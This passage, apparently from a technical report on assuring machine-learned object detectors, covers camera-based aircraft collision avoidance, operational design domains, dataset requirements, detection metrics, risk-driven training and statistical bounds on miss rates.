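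$$f = \frac{2800/2}{\tan 33^\circ} \approx 2156$$

and an object of width $W$ at distance $R$ covers $fW/R$ pixels. Each camera covers about 90 degrees horizontally, so the system needs three.

The table applies this to an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan and a fuselage 1.5 metres high, approaching head-on at a closing speed of 100 metres per second. The last column assumes a five-second reaction and then a climb at 1,500 feet per minute.

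| Distance | Wingspan in pixels | Fuselage height in pixels | Warning time | Height gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 22 | 3 | 10 s | 125 ft |
| 2 km | 11 | 1.6 | 20 s | 375 ft |
| 4 km | 5 | 0.8 | 40 s | 875 ft |

The aircraft needs 21 seconds of warning to gain 400 feet, the separation in the earlier TCAS example. The system must therefore confirm the intruder by the time it is 2.1 kilometres away, when its wings span about ten pixels and its fuselage is less than two pixels high.

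*HEROIC* (2026), a system for search robots, sets its maximum range at the distance where the target covers 30 pixels. By that standard, this camera would detect the aircraft at about 720 metres, leaving seven seconds, enough to climb 55 feet. A longer lens would increase the range but cover less of the sky, so getting 30 pixels at 2.1 kilometres would take about 18 cameras instead of three. Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images per second needs on the order of ten trillion operations per second for each camera, so the computing load would also grow sixfold.

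Combining many images can extend the detection range. Martin, Riseley and Ford (2021), in *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course*, tested a detector that accumulates faint evidence over time. It found a light twin-engined aircraft at an average of 1,635 metres with no false alarms. The result is encouraging, but they set the detection thresholds as low as they could without causing false alarms on the same recordings, so the absence of false alarms was guaranteed. New recordings might need higher thresholds, which could shorten the range. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, 1,635 metres leaves time to climb only about 280 feet. In a drone encounter with a closing speed of 40 metres per second, it gives 41 seconds, a much more comfortable margin.

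Wide-angle cameras have a much shorter detection range than radio-based systems. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) requires a drone's system to detect cooperative traffic at 20 nautical miles. At that distance, a 10-metre wingspan covers about 0.6 of a pixel in the camera described above.

Trains face a similar problem but can use a narrower lens. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² takes about a kilometre to stop. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is less than four pixels high in the same camera. A lens with a 14-degree field of view would raise this to 30 pixels. That field of view is wide enough on straight track, but on a curve the track may leave the picture.

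An intruder on a collision course is hard to detect by its movement, the cue that helps people notice distant objects. When two aircraft fly straight toward a collision at constant speed, each stays at the same bearing from the other, so the intruder hardly moves against the background, as Martin and colleagues explain. A method that looks for differences between successive images will probably miss it, and so may a network trained mostly on aircraft that crossed the view. The intruder does grow in the image, but mostly late in the approach. In the example above, its wingspan takes 20 seconds to grow from 5 pixels to 11, and only another 15 to reach 43, when it is five seconds away.

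### What preparation can lose

Masking, normalising and tiling all help the network, but each of these steps can also hide an aircraft.

Masking prevents false detections on the aircraft's own structure, but it creates a blind spot. An intruder on a collision course keeps a constant bearing, so if it starts behind a masked strut, it may stay there for the whole encounter. A second camera mounted elsewhere can cover the blind spot.

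Normalising each image by the standard deviation of its brightness can weaken the signal from a faint object. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and a distant aircraft is five levels darker than the sky around it. In a hazy image with a standard deviation of 20 levels, the difference after normalising is 5/20, or 0.25. If the image also contains bright cloud and dark ground, the standard deviation might be 60, and the difference the network receives falls to 5/60, or 0.083, even though the aircraft and the sky around it are the same.

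Tiling preserves detail, whereas shrinking the full frame to a width of 512 pixels would reduce a 22-pixel aircraft to fewer than three. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) describes a detector for aerial refuelling that does shrink the whole image, but there the other aircraft is close by. Tiles are better for distant traffic, although a tile edge may cut an aircraft in two. If the tiles don't overlap, a vertical edge cuts a 22-pixel aircraft in about 4% of positions. On a collision course, the edge can cut the aircraft at nearly the same place in image after image, so the resulting misses occur in succession and the confirmation rule gives little protection.

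Overlapping the tiles solves most of this. Covering the frame takes 54 tiles, in nine columns and six rows. When they are evenly spaced, neighbouring columns overlap by about 40 pixels, so any aircraft narrower than that appears whole in at least one tile. A 10-metre wingspan reaches 40 pixels at about 540 metres, and by then a useful system should already be tracking the aircraft. Some aircraft appear in two tiles, so later software has to merge the duplicate boxes.

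Cima and colleagues warn that the flight computer and the computers that trained the network may also implement the same operation differently, encode the input differently, or do the arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding. Flight hardware may also require the network to use 8-bit whole numbers, a conversion called quantisation. If 256 levels have to cover normalised values from −6 to 6, each step is about 0.047. The difference of 0.083 between the aircraft and the sky is then less than two steps, compared with five in the original image. Accuracy tests run only on the training computers could miss this loss, so the team has to repeat them on the flight hardware, with the flight version of every preparation step.

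### Writing the operating conditions down as data

An ODD for a learned component has to be detailed enough to determine which images belong in its dataset. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes how to define such an ODD. Engineers start with the operating conditions for the whole aircraft and assign part of them to each subsystem, then to the learned component with its pre- and post-processing, and finally to the model. At each level, they list parameters with their permitted ranges and, where relevant, how often each value occurs. The parameters cover the environment, the aircraft's state, and the health of the system, such as whether it must keep working after a sensor fails.

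Aircraft-level conditions still have to be translated into image properties. The operating parameters in the first column below come from Cima and colleagues, and the other columns show some of what these parameters imply for a camera fixed to the nose.

| Declared condition | Effect on the images | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch from −30° to 30°, roll from −60° to 60° | The horizon can lie near the top or bottom edge and tilt steeply | Climbs, descents and steep turns |
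| One hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset | The sun can be as low as 15° or less, inside the picture | Low sun from every side, including behind the intruder |
| At least 300 ft above the ground | The intruder may appear against terrain instead of sky | Fields, forest, water, towns and snow |
| −15 °C to 55 °C | Heat adds noise, and temperature changes can shift the focus | Images from cameras at both extremes |

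Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose recording each parameter in a table with its range, its expected distribution and the sensor that supplies it. They assume that any parameter missing from the table has no effect on the system, which developers then have to validate. That assumption is risky for cameras. For example, the parameter table from Cima and colleagues lists altitude, attitude and time of day, but not the terrain behind the intruder, which could easily change the miss probability.

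Kaakai and colleagues call data "novelty" when it falls inside the ODD according to the listed parameters but would fall outside if the list were complete. The traffic detector's first flight over snow could be an example, if the training data contained no snow. Run-time monitoring offers little protection, because a monitor would need the missing property among its parameters to recognise it. Engineers therefore have to find the missing parameter during development or learn about it in service.

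Unit errors can cause a similar problem. In one example involving an aircraft's take-off conditions, someone mistakenly scales an altitude of 20,000 feet to 2,000. The false value is within the normal range, so a range check accepts it.

The limits of the ranges need particular attention. Kaakai and colleagues distinguish edge cases, where one parameter is at its limit, from corner cases, where several are. A steep turn at the earliest permitted hour is a corner case for the traffic detector. Engineers can leave out corner cases that can't occur, such as a take-off from 15,000 feet, where no runways exist.

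### Requirements on the dataset

EASA expects developers to control how they collect, select and label data. The European body EUROCAE and the American standards organisation SAE are writing the detailed process standard for aviation, ED-324, which was still under development according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard's draft concepts to a network that finds runways during landing. A dataset is complete if it covers the ODD according to stated criteria. It is representative if it also matches the specified distribution of each parameter. Its labels must be accurate and unambiguous.

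Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If a condition occurs in one encounter in a thousand, a representative set of 10,000 images contains only ten of it, too few to measure a miss rate. Engineers need many more images of that condition, and then have to weight the results by how often it occurs.

For their refuelling detector, de Cacqueray and colleagues required each of four lighting conditions to make up 25% of the images, and 10% of the images to contain no receiving aircraft. Equal shares make it easy to compare lighting conditions, and the proportion of empty images may suit a tanker. For a traffic detector, though, almost every tile of almost every image is empty, so a test set with 10% empty images would provide very little information about how many false alarms a crew would get in an hour.

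Completeness is hard to check because each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations to test. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) divides each parameter into bins and requires at least one test in every relevant combination. For VerticalCAS, an algorithm that advises pilots to climb or descend, dividing relative altitude into 100 bins, time to closest approach into 60 and the two vertical speeds into 32 each already produces about 6 million combinations. Excluding combinations that are impossible or harmless reduced the space to verify by roughly 60%.

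This improves on a visual check of a few charts, but it suits VerticalCAS much better than a camera, because VerticalCAS takes only a few numbers as input and an image depends on far more properties. The method also doesn't handle categories without a natural order, such as terrain type. A single test per combination isn't strong evidence either, since a detector that misses one aircraft in five against forest would still pass a single forest test 80% of the time. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

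Cappi and colleagues checked whether their training images were representative by comparing them with their test images. The two sets had similar distributions of runway position and size, but both contained few close-up runways, which could bias training. This check is valid only if the test set reflects the ODD, because it can't reveal a bias that both sets share. Comparing both sets with independent records of real approaches would be a stronger check.

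Accurate labelling becomes difficult at long range. At 2 kilometres, the fuselage in the earlier example is less than two pixels high, so a labeller who places the box one pixel too high misses about half of it. Haze can also make labellers disagree about where the outline is.

### Pictures of collisions that rarely happen

Because it is unsafe to fly two crewed aircraft at each other to collect training images, Martin and colleagues put a camera on the ground under the approach path at Archerfield Airport in Australia and had a Partenavia P68 fly toward it repeatedly. Their dataset contains 55,521 images in 15 sequences, and some of the images show no aircraft. It reproduces the key feature of a collision course, which is that the other aircraft stays almost still in the image while appearing to grow.

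The dataset covers only one type of aircraft, approaching one airport over two days. The camera was fixed and pointed upward, so the recordings lack the vibration of flight and show the target against sky or cloud, not against the ground. In some sequences the landing lights become visible first, but an aircraft in cruise may not have them on. Because the images come from only 15 approaches, they provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Martin and colleagues marked the target's position by hand in some images and interpolated the rest, and they recommend using these labels only to check that a detector has found the right region.

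Simulators can generate the missing geometries and label them exactly. Katz and colleagues cite one example, AVOIDDS, a 2023 dataset and simulator for detecting intruding aircraft with cameras. Simulators can also change one condition at a time. FogDrive provides every scene in clear air and in three densities of fog, so differences in detection come from the fog rather than the traffic.

A simulator can only supply the conditions that it models. Cappi and colleagues generated most of their runway images with Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) to clear daylight. They were right to do so, because with a wider ODD they would have claimed performance that nobody had measured. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary the weather. Developers of a traffic detector have less room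 to narrow the ODD, because pilots fly by sight in haze and under cloud.

Unrealistic sensor models can also teach a network patterns that do not hold for real sensors. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* reports that bad weather in the driving simulator CARLA mainly affects the camera, while lidar and radar stay close to ideal. A network trained on such data could learn to rely on lidar in fog, where real lidar fails. The paper's dataset therefore adds physical models of rain and fog to the lidar data, but leaves radar unchanged because no validated model of how weather degrades it was available.

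Real flights are still needed to test whether any of this carries over. Gariel and colleagues recommend that an independent party collect the final test data, or at least that the data come from separate flights. Randomly splitting the images from one flight would put nearly identical pictures in the training and test sets, and the detector would score well because it had been trained on almost the same images. Separate flights prevent this, but each rare encounter can then be used only for training or only for testing.

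## Specifying and measuring the learned detector

Once a team has images that cover the declared conditions, it can count how often the detector misses an object and how often it marks something that isn't there. Both counts depend partly on how much confidence the engineers require before the system uses a box, and on how closely they require a box to match the object to count as correct.

### From boxes to scores

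The system discards every box whose confidence value is below a set threshold. A lower threshold keeps more faint objects but also more boxes around nothing. The confidence value isn't necessarily a probability, so 0.8 may mean different things on different detectors.

To score the remaining boxes, engineers compare them with boxes drawn by human labellers. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian is 20 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 750 pixels and together cover 1,250, so the IoU is 0.6. The detection counts as correct if the minimum IoU for a match is 0.5, but if the minimum is 0.7, it counts as a false detection and the pedestrian counts as missed.

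Other benchmarks compare the centres of the boxes instead. nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short driving scenes, accepts a match if the centres are within a threshold of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022, *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*). At the 4-metre threshold, a box in the next lane can count as correct.

With TP correct detections, FP false detections and FN missed objects, the two basic scores are

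$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects the detector finds, or one minus the miss rate. Suppose a test set contains five pedestrians and the detector produces six boxes. In each successive row of the table, the threshold is lowered just enough to include one more box.

| Confidence of the added box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
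|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | No | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | No | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Average precision (AP) summarises the table in one number. It adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the increase in recall:

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n = 0.2(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67) \approx 0.68$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this over all object classes, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

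AP combines the detector's results across all thresholds, but a vehicle runs at only one. At a threshold of 0.6, this detector finds three of the five pedestrians and raises one false detection. A safety engineer needs both figures and can't work them out from the AP of 0.68.

### Equal scores, unequal danger

AP also counts every object equally, so missing a pedestrian 10 metres ahead lowers recall by the same amount as missing one 100 metres ahead, although the detector has much less time to correct the nearer miss. Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², and so stops in 6.8 metres. If the pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, the detector has less than 0.4 seconds, or three more images at ten per second, to correct the miss before the car is too close to stop. At 100 metres, it has 11 seconds and over a hundred images.

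Two detectors can have the same AP and very different collision risks. Suppose each encounters 1,000 pedestrians, detects 900 and makes no false detections. Assume that a miss within 15 metres leads to a collision one time in 20, and a miss farther away one time in 10,000.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed within 15 m, out of 100 | 1 | 40 |
| Missed beyond 15 m, out of 900 | 99 | 60 |
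| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected collisions | 0.06 | 2.0 |

Detector B causes over thirty times as many collisions. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a milder example from real driving data, in which a detector had perfect precision and found five of nine objects in a street scene, but one of the four it missed was a cyclist in danger of being hit. The paper's proposed safety score drops to zero for that miss alone. This flags the scene, but the score would be zero whether the detector missed one cyclist or all of them.

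Even a correct detection can be dangerous if the box is slightly wrong. Suppose a car slows down for anything that leaves it less than 30 centimetres of clearance, and a van 2 metres wide is parked where it leaves a gap of 20 centimetres. If the detector's box is centred correctly but 30 centimetres too narrow, the gap appears to be 35 centimetres, and the car passes at full speed. The box's IoU is 0.85, which nearly any benchmark would count as a success.

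The direction of an error matters too. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares boxes that have the same IoU but lie on different sides of the true position. Suppose a truck occupies the road from 20 to 30 metres ahead. A box from 18 to 28 metres and a box from 22 to 32 metres both have an IoU of 0.67, but a planner using the second would overestimate the distance to the truck by two metres. Liao and colleagues therefore weight each point of the true box by $(r_c/r)^\alpha$, where $r$ is the point's distance from the car and $r_c$ is the distance of the box's centre. With $\alpha = 2$, and treating the truck as a line, the weighted overlap is 0.72 for the nearer box and 0.61 for the farther one.

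In one comparison by Liao and colleagues, at an intersection near Munich, adding roadside lidar to a car's own lidar raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5 out of 100. When they used the weighted overlap to decide which boxes were correct, the score rose only from 55.1 to 55.8. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

### Requirements for a pedestrian crossing

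Safety requirements for a detector should specify which objects it must find, where, and how accurately. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives such requirements from one requirement for the whole car, that it must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car drives itself in British towns, in daylight and variable weather, with a camera that takes 30 images a second.

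When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify every pedestrian on it or within a metre of it. It may miss each pedestrian in at most one image out of five, and it must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. It must also keep working after defined faults, such as a scratched lens. Among other requirements for the data, each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than necessary, because an arm left outside the label could hide a breach of the 50-centimetre limit.

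The 50 metres come from a top speed of 60 km/h and braking that removes 20 km/h every second. By these figures the car stops in 25 metres, not the roughly 50 that Gauerhof and colleagues state. The other 25 metres give the system 1.5 seconds, or 45 images, to find the pedestrian and react. However, the braking amounts to 5.6 m/s², which is harder than the word "comfortable" in their requirement suggests. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit of comfortable braking at 2 m/s². At that rate the car would need about 70 metres to stop, so the detector would have to work from farther away.

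The limit of one miss in five images could be an average or could apply to every five consecutive images. If it is an average, the detector could miss a pedestrian in 20 consecutive images and then find them in the next 80. If it applies to every five consecutive images, the detector may never miss the same pedestrian twice in a row. This second reading is very strict. A detector with independent misses and the 10% miss probability allowed in the taxiing example would break the limit in 8% of groups of five. To break it in fewer than one group in a thousand, the detector would need a miss probability of about 1%. The strict reading is better for safety, but a limit on consecutive misses would be clearer than either. At 60 km/h, the car travels another 56 centimetres for each image in which the detector misses the pedestrian.

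Gauerhof and colleagues then trained a network on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, and tested it against the requirements. They measured its log-average miss rate, which is the miss rate averaged over a range of false-detection rates. It was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, but varied widely with the pedestrian's size and how much of the pedestrian was hidden.

| Height in the image | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
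|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 47% | 54% | 62% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20% | 29% | 36% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8% | 16% | 26% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| 400–600 pixels | 11% | 21% | 31% |

The overall figure does not show the worst result, which comes at the distance that matters most for the decision to stop. If the camera covers 50 degrees horizontally and has the specified width of 1,280 pixels, an adult 50 metres away is about 47 pixels tall, just below the smallest group in the table. The detector would probably miss about half of these pedestrians, against a limit of one in five. The last row is also worrying because the miss rate rises again for the tallest pedestrians, who are usually the closest. These results make a detector like B in the constructed example more plausible than it looks.

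Snow seemed to make detection easier in several size groups. However, the videos show snow on the ground but none falling, and most come from a single location, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of snow itself.

Several requirements failed for lack of evidence. JAAD has no British crossings, no fog, no running pedestrians and no people with umbrellas or visible disabilities, and most of its pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the limit of one miss in five images because they had no software to follow each pedestrian through the video. These gaps would have been easy to overlook if the only requirement had been a high AP. Some of the data requirements are still too vague to test because they specify a "sufficient range" of weather, pedestrians and distances without defining "sufficient".

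A fuller specification for the crossing might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and a real project would derive them from its own stopping distances and safety objective.

| Property | Possible requirement | Problem that an average could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by distance | A separate minimum for 0–15, 15–30, 30–50 and 50–70 m | Misses close to the car |
| Recall by type and lighting | The same minimum for adults, children and wheelchair users, in overcast light, low sun and rain | A group or condition with few test images |
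| Consecutive misses | More than five in a row in at most 1 approach in 10,000 | Misses that cluster |
| Position | Nearest edge at most 50 cm farther away than in reality | Boxes that are too small or too distant |
| False detections | At most one unnecessary stop in 100 hours | A threshold set so low that the car keeps stopping |

Gauerhof and colleagues left out unnecessary stops, so their work has no counterpart to the last row. The separate minimums would already require 36 recall figures, one for each combination of four distances, three types of pedestrian and three kinds of light.

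### Weighting errors by their consequences

Another approach keeps a single score but gives dangerous errors more weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a criticality between 0 and 1, based on its present distance, how close it will come if it and the vehicle hold their speed and direction, and how soon. Each of these three values $x$ has a limit $Z$ and produces a partial score

$$\kappa_x = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{x^2}{Z^2}\right)$$

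and the three combine into

$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

Safety-weighted recall is then roughly the share of total criticality that the detector finds, instead of the share of objects. If the pedestrians in the constructed example have an average weight of 0.9 within 15 metres and 0.1 beyond, detector A scores 0.94 and detector B 0.77. Safety-weighted precision similarly gives more weight to false detections that would make the vehicle brake.

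They applied this to nine detectors on nuScenes, with 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations with the strictest matching distance, and it differed in 1,425 with the loosest. These counts are high partly because many of the detectors were nearly tied to begin with. In one example, the detector ranked first by AP led the second by 0.837 to 0.835, and weighting reversed the order. The two camera-only detectors stayed far behind the seven that used lidar.

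The formula also has weaknesses. An object halfway to all three limits has a criticality of 0.98, so the weights distinguish poorly between moderate and extreme danger. And because the numerator of the recall uses the detector's own estimates of position and speed, overestimating one object's criticality can offset missing another object. Suppose two cars each have a true criticality of 0.5. If the detector misses one and overestimates the other at 1.0, its safety-weighted recall is perfect. Using the true values throughout would fix this.

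Assuming straight-line motion works better for cars than for pedestrians, who can step off a kerb without warning. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a measure that allows for this uncertainty, along with a labelled dataset. *EPSM* (2025) adds the likely severity of the collision, which depends on speed, age and the type of object.

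Instead of choosing weights by hand, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner determine them. They trained a network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will go, given the map and the objects around it. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure the difference between the two predictions:

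$$PKL = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{true objects}) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position a time $\Delta$ later, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the predicted chance of stopping is 90% given the true objects but 10% when the detector misses a pedestrian, the divergence is about 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car that makes no difference to the prediction, the divergence is zero.

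When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL worsened more if those vehicles were nearer or faster, while the standard nuScenes score hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of faulty detections that the two scores ranked differently and asked which was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the one that PKL rated worse. This is modest support for PKL, because the respondents were online workers, some of whom seem to have misunderstood the task.

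Later results were mixed. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) scored every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The PKL and mAP rankings had a rank correlation of 0.93 overall, but only 0.47 among the best detectors. The choice of score therefore matters most when choosing between good detectors. At night, the mAP of a camera-only detector fell from 0.30 to 0.08, yet its PKL improved from 1.79 to 1.22. Guo and colleagues suggest that emptier roads made planning easier. This is a serious flaw for assurance, because a detector that finds almost nothing in the dark could pass a PKL limit on a quiet street. The scores also depend on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns against comparing scores from different planners.

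The best check is a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what it senses next. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and drove each along 36 routes. They then measured the linear correlation between each score and the number of collisions.

| Score | Correlation with collisions |
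|---|---|
| AP weighted by closeness to the car | 0.955 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 |

Plain AP did surprisingly well, and the two planner-based scores, neither of which was PKL, did worst. But the 16 detectors were eight designs, each saved halfway through training and again at the end. Such a wide range of quality makes high correlations easier to get, and Guo and colleagues found that agreement across a wide field can disappear among the leaders. Closed-loop testing is also slow, taking three days per detector compared with about four minutes for the scores. An earlier closed-loop study by Liao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 for mAP and 0.93 for a score that also checks whether each box covers the side of the object facing the car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics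 Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for planners. Simple path errors did not reliably predict driving performance, but a combination of three newer measures did, though on a sample of only eight planners.

Kaul and colleagues express errors in physical units, which are easier to connect to a requirement. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking that the car would need to avoid it. If the object is stationary at distance $R$, the car's speed is $v$ and its reaction time is $t$, this is

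$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}$$

For the car at 30 km/h, a missed pedestrian at 10 metres requires braking at 4.6 m/s², which is classed as critical. At 100 metres, the required braking is 0.36 m/s², which is hardly noticeable. A false detection is measured by the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. One phantom object lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 26 km/h.

Kaul and colleagues applied these measures to three systems on two datasets, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for being critical. On nuScenes cars, a system combining lidar and cameras had 454 critical false tracks, compared with 4,816 for one of the lidar systems, but it also had 919 critical misses, compared with 696. A developer who looked only at false tracks would therefore choose the system with more critical misses. The comparison isn't quite fair, because using the same confidence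 threshold of 0.1 for every system gives each a different balance between misses and false detections. Roughly 90% of the critical misses involved cars outside the vehicle's path, which the method counts because it ignores lanes. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend it for finding errors worth investigating, not for certification.

These weighted scores all seem best suited to helping a developer choose between detectors and find bad errors. None of them gives the probability of a collision, so they can't replace separate limits on misses, position errors and false detections.

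### Putting collision risk into training

A developer can also train the detector to prioritize avoiding the errors that matter most. Corso, Katz and colleagues did this in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) for a camera-based system that detects other aircraft and commands a climb or descent.

The first step is to calculate the expected cost of a missed detection at each moment of an encounter. The state $s$ includes the difference in altitude, how fast it is changing and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. When that time reaches zero, the cost is 150 metres minus the vertical separation, so a direct hit has a cost of 150. The algorithm works backwards from that moment, using a model of how often an ordinary detector finds the intruder, to calculate the expected cost $Q(s,0)$ of detecting the intruder now and $Q(s,1)$ of missing it. The parameter $\alpha$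 makes the calculation more cautious by averaging only over the worst outcomes.

This cost enters the training in two ways. The first is through the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. To the usual loss $\mathcal{L}$, Corso and colleagues add a risk term that depends on the detector's confidence $\hat p$ that an aircraft is present:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\big[\hat p\,Q(s,0) + (1-\hat p)\,Q(s,1)\big]$$

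The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to risk. If a detection lowers the expected cost from 90 to 40, raising the confidence by 0.1 lowers the risk term by $5\lambda$. If the detection lowers the expected cost only from 140 to 139, the same increase lowers the risk term by $0.1\lambda$. Training therefore raises confidence most where a detection would greatly reduce the expected cost.

Second, they generate more training images of states where the difference between a miss and a detection is large. A state's weight is highest when there is just enough time left to escape, and low when a collision is seconds away and no manoeuvre can prevent it. This is more sensible than weighting by distance alone, which gives the most weight to aircraft that the system can no longer avoid.

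They trained a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The baseline used the ordinary loss and intruders spread evenly across the camera's view. They trained each version three times and simulated 1,000 nearly head-on encounters. Without avoidance, every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as passing within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically. The new loss alone helped slightly. Choosing the images by risk cut near mid-air collisions by 33%, and doing both cut them by 37%.

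On 1,000 test images with evenly spread intruders, however, the detectors' scores differed by no more than the variation between training runs. The baseline had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.38, and the version with both changes had 0.79 and 0.39. The pair is a real counterpart to the two constructed detectors, because the changed version led to over a third fewer near-collisions with nearly the same average scores. The similar precision also shows that the safer detector did not simply report aircraft more often.

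The loss term helped much more in a simpler test, where a camera measured the angle of a pendulum so that a controller could balance it. The average time before the pendulum fell rose from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. The difference probably arises because an error in the angle, unlike a missed aircraft, can be in a safe direction. If the pendulum leans right and the network exaggerates the lean, the controller still pushes the correct way. Too much caution made the pendulum results worse, because an algorithm that assumes the worst every time predicts failure however accurate the network is.

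The aircraft result has important limits. The training and test images came from the same simulator, and every aircraft flew straight before the avoidance manoeuvre. Once the camera had detected an intruder, the system interrogated the intruder for the rest of its state, but a non-cooperative aircraft would not reply. The experiment therefore leaves out the distance errors that make camera-based avoidance difficult. It also has no tracker, so a single missed detection has a more direct effect than it would in a complete pipeline.

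Liao and colleagues report a similar effect for cars. They added their near-side-weighted overlap to the training loss of SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans a path. Averaged over ten training runs, the share of planned paths that hit something fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. A team selecting models by the standard score would have rejected the safer one. However, the test compared planned paths with recorded traffic, so other vehicles could not react to the car.

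Training by risk also makes the detector depend on the rest of the system. Corso and colleagues calculate how dangerous a miss is with one controller. Misses would be most dangerous at different moments with a controller that climbs faster or alerts earlier. If the controller changed, the team would have to recalculate the weights and probably retrain the detector, even if the camera and the traffic stayed the same.

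## Why the detector's error rate is hard to bound

Engineers measure a detector's miss rate on a finite set of images, so the true rate in use may be higher. A safety case needs an upper bound, a figure that the true rate is very unlikely to exceed. The four main ways to look for one are counting errors on a test set, applying the theory of how learning generalises, adding calibrated margins to the detector's bounding boxes, and proving mathematically how the network behaves.

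### Counting errors on a test set

Suppose a team draws $n$ test images independently and at random from the conditions of use. The detector gets a share $\hat R$ of them wrong, and $R$ is its true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\Pr(|R - \hat R| > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

To keep this chance below $\delta$, the team needs

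$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The inequality holds for any detector and any kind of image, as long as the sample is random and independent.

Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many images are needed to test the "No Entry" sign detector. The tolerance is 0.012, half the gap between the miss rates permitted in testing (0.1) and in use (0.124). The allowed probability $\delta$ that the measured miss rate differs from the true rate by more than this tolerance is 0.001. With these values, the test needs 26,393 independent images. Halving the tolerance would quadruple that number.

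Pai points out that the figure is pessimistic because the inequality has to hold for every possible distribution. With a miss rate near 0.1, the usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 images. That number is manageable, so sample size is not the main obstacle to bounding a single average miss rate.

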